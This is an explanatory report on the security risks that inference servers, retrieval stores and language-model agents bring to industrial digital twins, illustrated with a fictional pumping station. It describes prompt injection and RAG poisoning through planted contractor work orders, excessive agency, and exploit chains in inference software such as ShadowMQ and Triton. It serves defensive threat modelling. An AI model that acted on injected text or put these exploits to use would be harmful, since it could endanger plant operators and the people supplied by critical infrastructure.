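# Security risks of AI components in digital twins: inference servers and retrieval data stores

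## Digital twins and the AI software inside them

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical asset, such as a pump, a wind turbine or a power plant, that updates with live data from the asset. Engineers use twins to monitor equipment remotely, estimate quantities that no sensor measures, predict when a part will fail, and test changes before making them on the real machine. Some twins also send commands back to the asset. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) work with a very small twin of an incubator, a closed box with a heater and several temperature sensors. The twin uses the sensor readings and a thermal model of the box to control the heater.

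The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) traces the name to about 2010, when NASA engineers were planning simulations that would mirror the life of an individual flying vehicle. The idea has since spread to factories, hospitals and cities, and its meaning has loosened. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found several definitions in use and no consensus. It also describes a trend from monitoring towards remote control, in which people manipulate the model and the real object changes to match.

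### Models, shadows and twins

A common typology sorts these systems by the direction of automatic data flow. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfeiffer, Zhang et al., 2025) illustrates it with cars. A digital model has no automatic data link to the asset. For example, a designer's CAD model of a car stays the same whatever happens to the car. A digital shadow, such as a digital dashboard showing speed and mileage, receives data automatically from the asset but sends none back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so a change to the digital object also changes the physical one.

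The typology is awkward to apply to a common arrangement in which a monitoring dashboard recommends slowing a pump down and an operator does so by hand. Nothing flows back to the pump automatically, so on a strict reading this is at most a digital shadow. In *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, Liu and David (2026) do not count monitoring software in general as a twin, because it has no control over the equipment and typically no central model of the equipment's state. But they also cite a finer distinction from David and Bork that allows for human involvement. A human-actuated twin cannot operate the equipment and issues work orders to staff instead, while a human-supervised twin could operate it but may not do so on its own.

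The National Academies take the other view. Their definition centres on two-way interaction, but a person can make the decision on the return path. *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025) also counts systems whose recommendations are carried out by human operators. On this view, the dashboard qualifies if live data update the model behind it and that model can make predictions. A screen that only displays pressures is not a twin on either view.

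For security, whether a system is called a digital twin or a digital shadow matters less than how its output reaches the physical asset. False advice can reach a pump through a direct control connection or through a person, who may or may not notice the error. The terms are also used loosely. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) describes a system that is a shadow by the paper's own definition, because cybersecurity makes control by a twin highly unlikely there, but it still uses the word "twin". A definition broad enough to cover all these cases is a model of a physical asset that is synchronised with the asset by live data and may send commands back to it.

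### The industrial equipment and its levels

The machinery behind an industrial twin belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Much of this equipment is controlled by programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that directly drive devices such as valves and motors. A PLC repeatedly reads a sensor measurement, such as the pressure in a pipe, compares it with the setpoint (the value the operators want), and adjusts a valve or motor to reduce the difference. Anyone who can change the setpoint can therefore change how the equipment runs without touching the PLC's program.

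A historian is the database that stores a site's sensor readings over time, which makes it the natural source of data for a prediction model. A safety instrumented system is an independent control system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. How independent it is depends on its design. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), engineers historically kept such systems physically separate from the rest of the controls, but some modern ones can communicate with the control system.

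Engineers often use the Purdue model to arrange this equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the office systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models |
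| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies locally |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of OT data |

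Prediction models thus usually sit somewhere in levels 0 to 3 and language models in levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a device on level 4 cannot communicate directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. Many sites also place a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone, between segments. A twin that includes a language model is hard to fit into this arrangement, because it needs readings from the lowest levels and software that runs on the highest. If it is to act on the equipment, it also needs a path for sending commands back down.

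### What each AI part does

A prediction model turns past readings into an expectation. Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticTwin*, set out a clear version. From earlier readings, the time of day and the season, their twin computes the readings it expects at time *t*, written x̂ₜ. Subtracting these from the actual readings xₜ gives the residual:

rₜ = xₜ − x̂ₜ

Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average squared residual on past data, so a large residual in operation indicates a departure from the usual pattern. A second model, a classifier, uses the readings, the expected values and the residuals to label the fault as a sudden spike, a slow drift, a sensor stuck at one value, or a replay, in which old recorded values replace the current ones. The classifier is necessary because a residual alone does not show whether the machine has changed or only the sensor.

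A trained model is a file of numbers. To run it, a program called an inference engine loads the file and computes the model's outputs from its inputs. An inference server is a network service built around the engine. It receives requests from other programs and returns the results. One server can supply a dashboard, a scheduling tool and an assistant at the same time. Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*, used Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own machine. Their model was fairly small, at 4.9 gigabytes, and took 15 to 30 seconds to write a report on the state of a water network. They chose local hosting because it costs nothing per query, keeps the data in the building and keeps working when the internet connection fails.

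A language-model assistant takes text and produces text. In a digital twin, it usually explains what other software has computed. When Fasha and colleagues simulated a burst pipe, ordinary Python code found the 15 pipes whose flow had changed by more than one litre per second. The language model used that result to write the emergency report, which recommended isolating the affected zone immediately.

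A language model does not learn a particular site's manuals or repair history from its general training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies them when a user asks a question. As Fiter and colleagues describe it, software splits the documents into short passages, converts each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the embeddings in a vector database. The software then converts the user's question into an embedding too, fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, and adds them to the model's prompt. The documents, embeddings and indexes together make up the retrieval data store.

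Such a store can include records written by software as well as documents written by people. Hasan and colleagues give their assistant two sources. The first is a hand-checked list of fault types, each with symptoms, possible causes and a remedy. For drift, the remedy is to recalibrate the sensor. The second is a repository of past anomalies. Whenever the classifier detects a fault, the system automatically saves a record there, which the assistant can later retrieve as a precedent.

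An agent with tools goes further than an assistant because it can call functions. Its language model produces output in a fixed format, which surrounding software turns into function calls. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a Stuttgart dissertation (Xia, 2026), places the twin between the agent and the machinery. The twin provides a representation (current readings and a description of the system) and services (functions that the agent can call). The agent's standing instructions and the twin's data are separate in this design, but the software joins them into a single text before the model processes them.

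### How far the published designs have got

The water-network design by Fasha and colleagues includes nearly every part described so far. In the design, an agent compares sensor readings with a hydraulic simulation every 5 to 15 minutes, retrieves the relevant operating policies, and calls functions that close valves, change pump speeds or shut off a zone. Critical functions require an operator's approval. The prototype has only a simulation of a district in Amman with 1,164 junctions, rules that flag anomalies, and the written reports. Its policies were written into the prompt instead of being retrieved, and the control functions and live data feed remain future work. Under the strict typology, the prototype is therefore a digital model, although the full design would qualify as a digital twin.

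Hasan and colleagues connected a prediction model, a classifier, stored knowledge and several language-model agents. They tested the combination on real weather data (temperature, dew point and humidity) with artificial faults added. The agents advise an operator but issue no commands. Xia reports more ambitious prototypes, in which language models plan tasks and issue control commands to automation systems, but still finds human intervention necessary in safety-critical conditions. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) uses the twin as a simulator to check the agents' control actions.

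The best evidence of daily industrial use comes from *SuSi-RAG* (2026), which describes a retrieval system for equipment maintenance but does not present it as a digital twin. The system has run on a Bosch production line for eight months and had answered 10,664 questions by April 2026. Users flagged 529 of the answers, and maintenance experts confirmed 400 as wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true error rate may be higher. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Filomeno and colleagues, 2026) studies retrieval from long technical manuals and concludes that it helps operators react promptly to failures, provided somebody cross-checks a recommendation before acting on it.

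Researchers have combined these components, mostly in laboratories. Public evidence of a complete digital twin in which a language-model agent controls working equipment is much harder to find.

### A fictional pumping station

A hypothetical water-pumping station shows how the parts fit together. Its pumps lift treated water from a reservoir into a town's mains. At level 0, sensors measure flow, pressure, motor current and the vibration of each pump's bearings. At level 1, a PLC varies the pumps' speed to hold the outlet pressure at a setpoint of 5.2 bar. At level 2, operators monitor the station on a SCADA screen. At level 3, the historian records every reading, and an inference server runs a model that predicts wear.

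The assistant sits on the business network, at level 4. Its language model runs on its own inference server, and its retrieval data store holds pump manuals, operating procedures and ten years of work orders, to which staff and outside contractors keep adding. A copy of the historian in the demilitarised zone supplies the assistant with readings and wear estimates. The agent is the same language model with two tools. One fetches the current state of the twin. The other places a proposed pressure setpoint in a queue on level 3, where it waits until an operator accepts or rejects it on the SCADA screen. The SCADA software writes the new value to the PLC only if the operator accepts it. In the terminology that Liu and David report, this is a human-supervised twin.

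The station also has a safety instrumented system, which has its own pressure sensor and stops the pumps at 7 bar. NIST associates such systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, and a real waterworks might use something simpler.

At 2:10 one morning, the sensor on pump 2 measures a bearing vibration of 4.6 millimetres per second. The value passes through the PLC and the SCADA system to the historian, which stores it with a time stamp. A few minutes later, a small program fetches the latest readings and sends them to the inference server, where the inference engine runs the wear model. The model predicts a value of 3.1 for a healthy bearing at this speed, so the residual is 1.5, and it has been growing all week. The server returns an estimate of 18 days until the bearing reaches its wear limit. The program adds the estimate to the twin's state, and an amber mark appears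 beside pump 2 on the operators' screen.

In the morning an operator asks the assistant whether pump 2 can run until the planned shutdown in three weeks. The software converts her question into an embedding, and the vector database returns four passages. Two are from the manual and cover vibration limits. The third is a work order from last spring, in which a technician noted that the bearing ran more quietly at lower pressure. The fourth is about a different pump and is irrelevant. The software combines the passages, the wear estimate, the question and the assistant's standing instructions into one prompt and sends it to the language model's server. Within seconds, the server returns the answer that the bearing will probably not last at the present load, but that a lower pressure might extend its life. The agent then uses its second tool to propose a setpoint of 4.8 bar.

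The operator checks that 4.8 bar will still supply the houses on the hill, and accepts the change. The SCADA software writes the new setpoint to the PLC, and the pumps slow down. The wear estimate, the manual passages and the technician's note all reached her through software, and she has not seen the bearing herself. The safety instrumented system has not acted, because a move from 5.2 to 4.8 bar stays far from its limit.

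## What it means to add attack surface, and how threats are modelled

The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an attacker can send data to it, take data from it or change its behaviour. At the pumping station, these include the assistant's chat page, the network port of each inference server and the page where contractors upload their work orders. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a server that runs commands without checking who sent them. A threat is a person or event that could cause harm, such as an extortionist who wants to stop the pumps and demand money. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

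Attack surface, vulnerability and risk can vary separately. The chat page is part of the attack surface even if it has no vulnerability. A badly flawed server poses little risk in a locked room with no network connection, because almost nobody can reach it. The same flaw poses more risk if the pumps supply a hospital than if they fill an ornamental lake. Knowing that AI adds attack surface is therefore not enough to tell how much risk it adds, or sometimes whether it adds any.

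### The risks of a twin without AI

Digital twins had security problems before they had AI parts. Voas and colleagues list five features that need special attention. First, twins rely on many cheap, networked sensors, which may send unreliable data and can be hard to upgrade. Second, they collect the readings in one place, so an attacker who compromises the twin gets all the data at once, without the difficulty of taking over hundreds of scattered devices one at a time. Third, they display the asset, and an attacker who controls the display can trick an operator into damaging the equipment. The fourth feature, remote control, makes this worse, because an intruder can understand the twin's high-level controls more easily than the raw signals and can use them while the screen shows nothing unusual. The fifth is shared standards for describing and accessing twins. Voas and colleagues describe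 no particular attack involving these standards and mainly ask standards bodies to make access secure, but one method of attack could work at many sites.

Some of these risks existed before digital twins. A SCADA system also collects readings, displays them and sends commands, so the pumping station had a central point of attack long before it had a twin. The twin adds a second copy of the data, closer to the office network. It also adds forecasts, which an operator cannot check as easily as a pressure reading.

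Alcaraz and Lopez (2022), in *Digital Twin*, sort potential threats by the technology involved and by four layers of the twin's work: exchanging data with the asset, managing and synchronising the data, modelling, and showing results to people and other programs. An attacker who tampers with a sensor gives the twin false readings, which make its simulation wrong and may lead to bad decisions about the real process. An attacker who breaks into the twin's server can move from there towards the equipment. Their survey covers AI as one of several component technologies, along with edge computing and big data.

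Abdullahi, Zare and Lazarova-Molnar (2024), in *Cybersecurity in Distributed Industrial Digital Twins*, use the same four layers and suggest that distributed twins may be more exposed than conventional systems because of their many network connections, remote management, edge devices and open standards. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, argue that malware and denial-of-service attacks are not specific to twins but do more damage there because a twin needs a constant flow of accurate data. These surveys infer what could go wrong from how twins are designed, so they are useful for deciding what to ask about a site but are a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

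### Whether AI adds risk

Fernandez, Neupane and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Privacy Attacks Against Digital Twin Systems in AI-Robotics*, state flatly that a robotic system's attack surface increases if it uses twin or AI models. Getting from there to greater risk takes an argument with three premises:

1. AI adds interfaces that an attacker can reach.
2. Some of those interfaces have flaws or accept untrusted data.
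3. The twin connects them to valuable data or to equipment.

The pumping station illustrates the claim about interfaces. Suppose its twin had six interfaces before anyone added AI: the sensor network, the PLC, the SCADA server, the historian, the historian's copy in the demilitarised zone, and the database that holds the twin's state. The AI parts add six more: the inference server for the wear model, the inference server for the language model, the chat page, the upload page for documents, the vector database, and the queue for proposed setpoints.

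However, a new system may also replace an old one. If the wear model replaces a monitoring program whose maker stopped fixing its flaws years ago, the station may end up safer even with more interfaces. Existing software at water utilities is often poorly secured. *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure* (Elleman, Christian and Hale, 2026) cites a US government assessment that found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 drinking water systems serving 26.6 million people. The objection is weaker for the assistant, because no earlier software at the station read contractors' work orders and proposed a pressure based on them. The assistant therefore adds a new path from work orders to proposed pressures without replacing a less secure one.

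Inference servers can have programming errors, like any network service, and developers have sometimes copied a flaw from one inference engine into another. Untrusted data is a separate problem that can remain even when the code has no errors. A language model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input, which is called prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, advises developers to assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do.

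It is much less clear how often prompt injection happens. OWASP's 2026 list ranks it first, as earlier editions did, but Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but the record would look the same if experts overrated the danger. The evidence is better for excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. This risk rose from sixth place to third. In a statement that OWASP (2026) published about a month after the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

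The main objection to the claim about connections is the read-only twin, which sends no commands. An attacker who takes over such a twin cannot use its normal functions to change a setpoint, which limits the harm. But the data may be worth stealing. Abdullahi and colleagues point out that a twin can contain details of confidential processes and even credentials for other systems. False output can also do damage. If an attacker changed the wear estimate for pump 2 from 18 days to 200, the operators might leave a failing bearing in service.

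"Read-only" may also describe only what the twin's own software does. If the computer that runs it has a network route to the PLC, an intruder on that computer can install a different program that sends commands to the PLC. Lam and colleagues note that attackers often use one compromised device to reach the rest of a system.

The argument therefore holds only for some installations. AI raises the risk at a site when it opens a path from someone the owner does not fully trust to something worth protecting, and the owner has not closed an equally bad path to offset it. A wear model on an isolated machine may not meet these conditions. The station's assistant, which takes in contractors' text and can propose a setpoint, does meet them, although requiring the operator's approval makes the path harder to use.

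### What the number of interfaces tells you

A simple calculation shows what doubling the interfaces could do. Suppose each one has a 5% chance per year of containing a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and that the chances are independent. The 5% is an invented figure. The chance that a particular interface has no such flaw is 0.95, and the chance that none of *n* interfaces has one is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore:

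P(at least one flaw) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 26.5% for the station's original 6 interfaces and 46% for all 12. The chance does not quite double because in some years two or more interfaces have flaws.

Independence is doubtful because developers build different products from the same libraries. Both of the station's inference servers might use the same engine, and the chat page and the upload page might share a web framework. In the extreme case, every interface runs identical code, so they all have the same flaws.

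| Yearly chance, if each interface has a 5% chance of a flaw | 6 interfaces | 12 interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flaw, independent code | 26.5% | 46% |
| At least one flaw, identical code | 5% | 5% |
| Flaws in every interface, independent code | 1 in 64 million | 1 in 4,096 trillion |
| Flaws in every interface, identical code | 5% | 5% |

Real sites fall somewhere in between. If all 12 interfaces share a library with a 3% yearly chance of a flaw, and each has enough code of its own to raise its total chance to 5%, the chance of at least one flaw is about 24%, roughly half the figure for independent code. But the chance that all 12 are vulnerable at once is at least 3%.

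Whether shared or independent code is worse depends on what an attacker needs. On these numbers, shared code looks better if a single flaw anywhere is enough to get in, but much worse if the attacker has to break through two interfaces in a row. The chance that both have a flaw is 0.25% with independent code and 5%, or twenty times as high, with identical code, where the attacker can also use the same attack on both. One update might repair both, provided somebody installs it in time.

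The calculation also gives every interface the same weight, so a chat page that every employee can open counts as much as a PLC behind two firewalls. A flaw can do harm only if someone finds it, reaches it and has a reason to use it.

### Four attackers

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Security teams usually start by drawing the system and marking its trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. The pumping station has trust boundaries where a contractor's document enters the retrieval data store, where the agent's proposal passes from level 4 to level 3, and where the SCADA software writes a setpoint to the PLC. The prompt also contains trust boundaries, because the operator's question, the assistant's standing instructions and the contractors' notes deserve different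 degrees of trust, but no firewall separates them.

An outsider starts with no account and no permission to be on the network. In November 2023, as Elleman and colleagues recount, a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised PLCs at water utilities in North America, Europe and Australia, and service in at least one community was disrupted for two days. The group reached the controllers directly, without going through an AI component. Outsiders are likely to take the easiest way in, so AI components matter to them mainly if they provide an easier one, such as an inference server left open to the internet.

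Document contributors, such as the station's contractors, have permission to add text to the retrieval data store but not to operate the controls. A contractor who earns money from repairs might write work orders falsely claiming that bearings of this type fail early, hoping the assistant will repeat the claim. Before the assistant existed, a false work order could mislead only someone who happened to read it, but now software may retrieve it whenever a question is close enough to it in meaning.

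A supplier of the model, the inference server or other software may be dishonest or, more often, the victim of someone else's attack. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that the supply chain for language models includes third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) as well as ordinary software. What the customer can do about these risks depends on who runs each component. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a customer who uses a hosted model leaves the model and its servers to the supplier, but remains responsible for the prompts, the retrieved data and the permissions of any tools. A customer who runs someone else's model must also check the model file, isolate the server and install updates. A customer who trains a model is also responsible for the training data and process. The pumping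 station runs an outside language model on its own server and may have trained the wear model on its own readings, so OWASP's advice to record the responsibilities separately for each component would suit it.

An insider already has legitimate access to sensitive parts of the system. An operator can change the outlet pressure on the SCADA screen, so the AI components give her little extra power over the pumps, but they may help her hide sabotage. Lam and colleagues list insider tampering with models among the threats specific to AI. For example, an engineer who altered the wear model could make a deliberate breakdown look like a bad prediction.

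An outsider who steals a contractor's password can do whatever the contractor can do, so a careful threat model covers both the honest owner of an account and a thief using it.

### Applying the frameworks to the pumping station

Several published frameworks help a team to think of attacks that it might otherwise forget. They differ a good deal in what they list.

| Framework | Contents | Example at the pumping station |
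|---|---|---|
| STRIDE (Microsoft) | Six types of threat to check against each part of a diagram | Someone alters a proposed setpoint while it waits in the queue |
| ATT&CK for ICS (MITRE) | Methods of attacking industrial control systems | An intruder on the control network sends the PLC a new setpoint |
| ATLAS (MITRE) | Methods of attacking AI systems | A contractor plants a false work order for the assistant to retrieve |
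| Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP) | Ten ranked risks of software that uses language models | The agent has permission to write to the PLC directly |

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team draws a diagram of data flows, data stores, programs and trust boundaries, then checks each part for these six types of threat. This is quick and productive for the queue of proposed setpoints. Could another program pretend to be the agent (spoofing)? Could someone change 4.8 bar to 3.8 while the proposal waits (tampering)? Could an operator deny having accepted the proposal, because the software keeps no log (repudiation)? Could an outsider read the queue (information disclosure), or fill it with thousands of proposals so that operators miss the real one (denial of service)? Could the agent's account accept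 proposals as well as make them (elevation of privilege)?

STRIDE is less helpful with the contractor's false work order, because none of its six headings directs attention to a genuine document with false contents. The contractor is who he says he is, has permission to upload the document, and has not altered anyone else's. With some effort, an analyst could classify this as tampering with the assistant's answers, or as elevation of privilege, since a person who is only allowed to write notes ends up influencing the pressure.

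The standard STRIDE diagram also has no symbols for water, chemicals or electricity, or for the pipes and cables that carry them. Elleman and colleagues added these in an extension called CPSTRIDE. They used it with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to examine a representative water treatment plant, and listed threats from aerial and underwater drones to 53 elements of the plant, or 58% of the total. They think ordinary STRIDE would probably have missed these threats. The 58% figure depends on how finely they divided up the plant, and it measures gaps in the older diagrams, not the likelihood of drone attacks. The model also needed ten rounds of conversation, and in some of them its output broke the method's rules. Physical attacks on treatment plants do happen. In 2013 an intruder at a plant in Chatsworth, Georgia, tampered with the chemical settings, which affected about 400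 residents.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of tactics (an attacker's goals) and techniques (ways of achieving them). MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) lists 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques in the version for industrial control systems. Sub-techniques describe techniques in finer detail, and MITRE first added them to this version in April. The October release describes new campaigns against US water utilities, which makes ATT&CK the most direct source on what attackers have done at places like the pumping station. However, MITRE put the release's new techniques concerning AI in the Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary business systems. A team that used only the industrial matrix could therefore trace an intruder from the control network to the PLC but overlook the assistant on level 4.

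ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI systems. Its spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, two of which, RAG Poisoning and False RAG Entry Injection, fit the false work order well. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates ATLAS as the most comprehensive catalogue it reviewed in its coverage of attacks on models and their supply chain. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) counts more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a single project. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists several attacks that ATLAS did not then include, such as Rowhammer, which changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells.

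Fernandez and colleagues identified a gap in ATLAS that particularly concerns twins. Many twins contain a model that engineers wrote from the laws of physics, without machine learning. Suppose the pumping station had such a model of the pressure throughout the town's mains. An attacker who could query it might record thousands of inputs and outputs and train a machine-learning model to imitate it, without copying a file. The attacker could then use this private replica to work out, for example, which valve to close to cut off the most houses. In 2024 they therefore proposed that ATLAS should cover physics-based models under exfiltration, its heading for theft, whether the models are copied through queries or stolen as files.

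The idea is plausible, because engineers already train fast imitations of slow physics simulations for their own use. The number of queries an attacker would need to build a working twin depends on the model. The proposal deals only with theft, so it leaves out an attacker who alters the pressure model to make it give wrong answers, which could easily be the more serious attack at a waterworks.

OWASP's list is the easiest to use and the narrowest. The 2026 version lists, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (requests that use up computing power or money), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says the categories are the same as in 2025, with one renamed and eight in a different order.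 Several categories translate directly into checks at the pumping station. For improper output handling, for instance, the team should check whether the queue would accept a proposed pressure of 48 bar if the language model left out a decimal point.

The list does not cover the wear model, which is not a language model, or the PLC and the pumps. OWASP says the list is incomplete and recommends its longer AI Exchange, which covers all types of AI, for full coverage. The ranking also reflects language-model applications in general, most of which do not control machinery. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, but a site whose assistant depends on documents from outside contractors might reasonably put them near the top. A separate OWASP list, from December 2025, covers autonomous agents.

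The frameworks have different gaps, so they work better in combination. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps of an attack that involve AI and ATT&CK for the steps around them. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. At the pumping station, ATLAS would cover the planted work order and its retrieval, and ATT&CK for ICS would cover the change to the PLC's setpoint.

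Between those steps, an operator looks at a proposal on a screen and clicks "accept". OWASP's misinformation category includes false output that is credible enough to influence a human decision. But this operator may or may not notice that 3.8 bar is too low for the houses on the hill, depending on what else her screen shows and how well she knows the town. The team can only find that out by asking her.

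## Flaws in inference server software

The pumping station's two inference servers are ordinary network programs, and such servers are often large. Researchers have found many flaws in them, most of them unrelated to what the model predicts or writes.

If a stranger can send the inference server a message that makes it run the stranger's program, the server software has a flaw, and a more accurate model would leave the server just as exposed. A wrong prediction is a different problem. For example, the wear model might give a failing bearing another 60 days because its training data contained no fault of that kind, and better training data may correct that mistake. Attackers can also craft readings that cause a well-trained model on a sound server to make a false prediction. This is an attack on the model, so updating the server will not stop it.

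### What an inference server exposes

The twin only needs to send readings to the wear model's server and get an estimate back, but most inference servers have several other entry points an attacker could use. A management interface lets engineers load, replace or remove models. Large models often run as several worker processes, sometimes on separate machines, which exchange messages through their own network ports. Processes on the same machine may use shared memory, a region that several programs can read and write, to avoid copying large arrays. A cache stores intermediate results so that the server does not process the same opening of a prompt twice.

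Other programs may run alongside the server. A model registry is a catalogue of trained models and their versions, and the server can fetch the model it needs from there. A gateway receives requests from many applications, checks their access keys and forwards each request to a model, which may run locally or at a commercial provider.

The station's staff would probably think first of the request interface, because they use it. Developers built the internal links for their own programs and often did not check who was connecting. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) traces the problem in vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, to an early assumption that only trusted callers would connect. That assumption was fine in 2023, when most users were researchers running models on their own premises, but it suits customer-facing services much less well.

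### How data can run as code

Before sending complex data to another program, a program serialises it, or converts it into a string of bytes. The receiving program then deserialises the bytes, or rebuilds the data from them. Some formats, such as JSON, can describe only simple data such as numbers, text and lists, while Python's built-in format, pickle, can describe almost any Python object. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as its contents, and Python executes those instructions during deserialisation. Whoever writes the pickle can therefore run code on the machine that opens it.

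Suppose one process at the pumping station sends another the reading "pump 2, 4.6 millimetres per second". If the message is in JSON, an attacker who forges it can supply a false number or nonsense, but the receiving program can check for both. With pickle, a forged message can contain code that runs during decoding, before the program can check the reading. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy, an engine for language models, checked whether each message was of the expected type only after pickle had finished decoding it.

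Pickle is convenient and poses little risk when used between trustworthy programs. It becomes risky when a program loads pickles received through a network port that requires no login.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack. The software used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between processes, and called a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step, without checking who had sent it. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference software from several companies, and in November 2025 it published the flaws under the name ShadowMQ.

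Developers had copied the code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another inference engine, began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. Oligo gives no similar evidence of copying for Llama Stack or NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have chosen the same convenience function independently.

| Project | Response reported by Oligo |
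|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024: replaced pickle with a JSON-based format |
| vLLM | May 2025: made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025: added a check that messages come from a holder of a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research software) | No fix |

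A flaw in copied code is harder to fix than one in a shared library. One corrected release of a library can fix the flaw in every program that uses it, but each copy has to be fixed separately. vLLM's change to its engine therefore did not fix the copied code in SGLang.

Oligo sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But four developers changed their products in response, and Oligo recorded working demonstrations against TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. Its claim about exposure is weaker. It found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet by searching for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the greeting does not show whether the program behind it loads pickled data. Some of the ports clearly belonged to working inference servers, but the search could not establish how many were vulnerable.

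Flaws of this kind have kept appearing. In March 2026 CERT/CC published two more in SGLang, one in its image and video generation module and one in a feature that splits the work between machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In July *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, the Spanish national cybersecurity institute, described another in a backup feature. LMDeploy had the flaw until version 0.16.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* records it in KTransformers up to version 0.5.3, and Ferris mentions a case in LightLLM in September. The later cases may be copies or new mistakes. The difference hardly matters to SGLang's users, because the new flaws were in different features and repairing the first file did not fix them.

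Most of these flaws can also be exploited only under certain conditions. In SGLang, the operator must have enabled the affected feature, and the attacker must be able to reach its port. A site that runs a small model in one process may have no such port.

### The Triton chain

NVIDIA's Triton is an inference server that can run models from many machine-learning libraries, which would make it a natural choice for a wear model. In August 2025 the security company Wiz published *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, which describes a series of flaws in the server's Python backend that an attacker could exploit one after another. This backend runs models written in Python. One of its processes receives requests, and a second loads and runs the model. The two communicate through a region of shared memory with a long, unpredictable name.

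The chain has three steps:

1. The attacker sends an unusually large request that makes the backend fail. The error message that comes back includes the full name of the internal memory region.
2. Triton has a documented feature that lets clients name a shared memory region of their own for inputs and outputs, which saves sending large arrays over the network. The software did not check that the region really belonged to the client. The attacker could therefore name the internal one, and then read it and write to it through ordinary requests.
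3. The internal region also contains control data, including pointers (numbers that tell a program where in memory to look) and messages between the two processes. By altering these, an attacker could make the backend misbehave and potentially take over the server.

Wiz describes the first two steps precisely. For the third, it outlines possible methods but withholds the details, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how reliably the chain leads to a takeover. NVIDIA took the report seriously enough to assign three CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws, and to release a fix, version 25.07, on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the problem.

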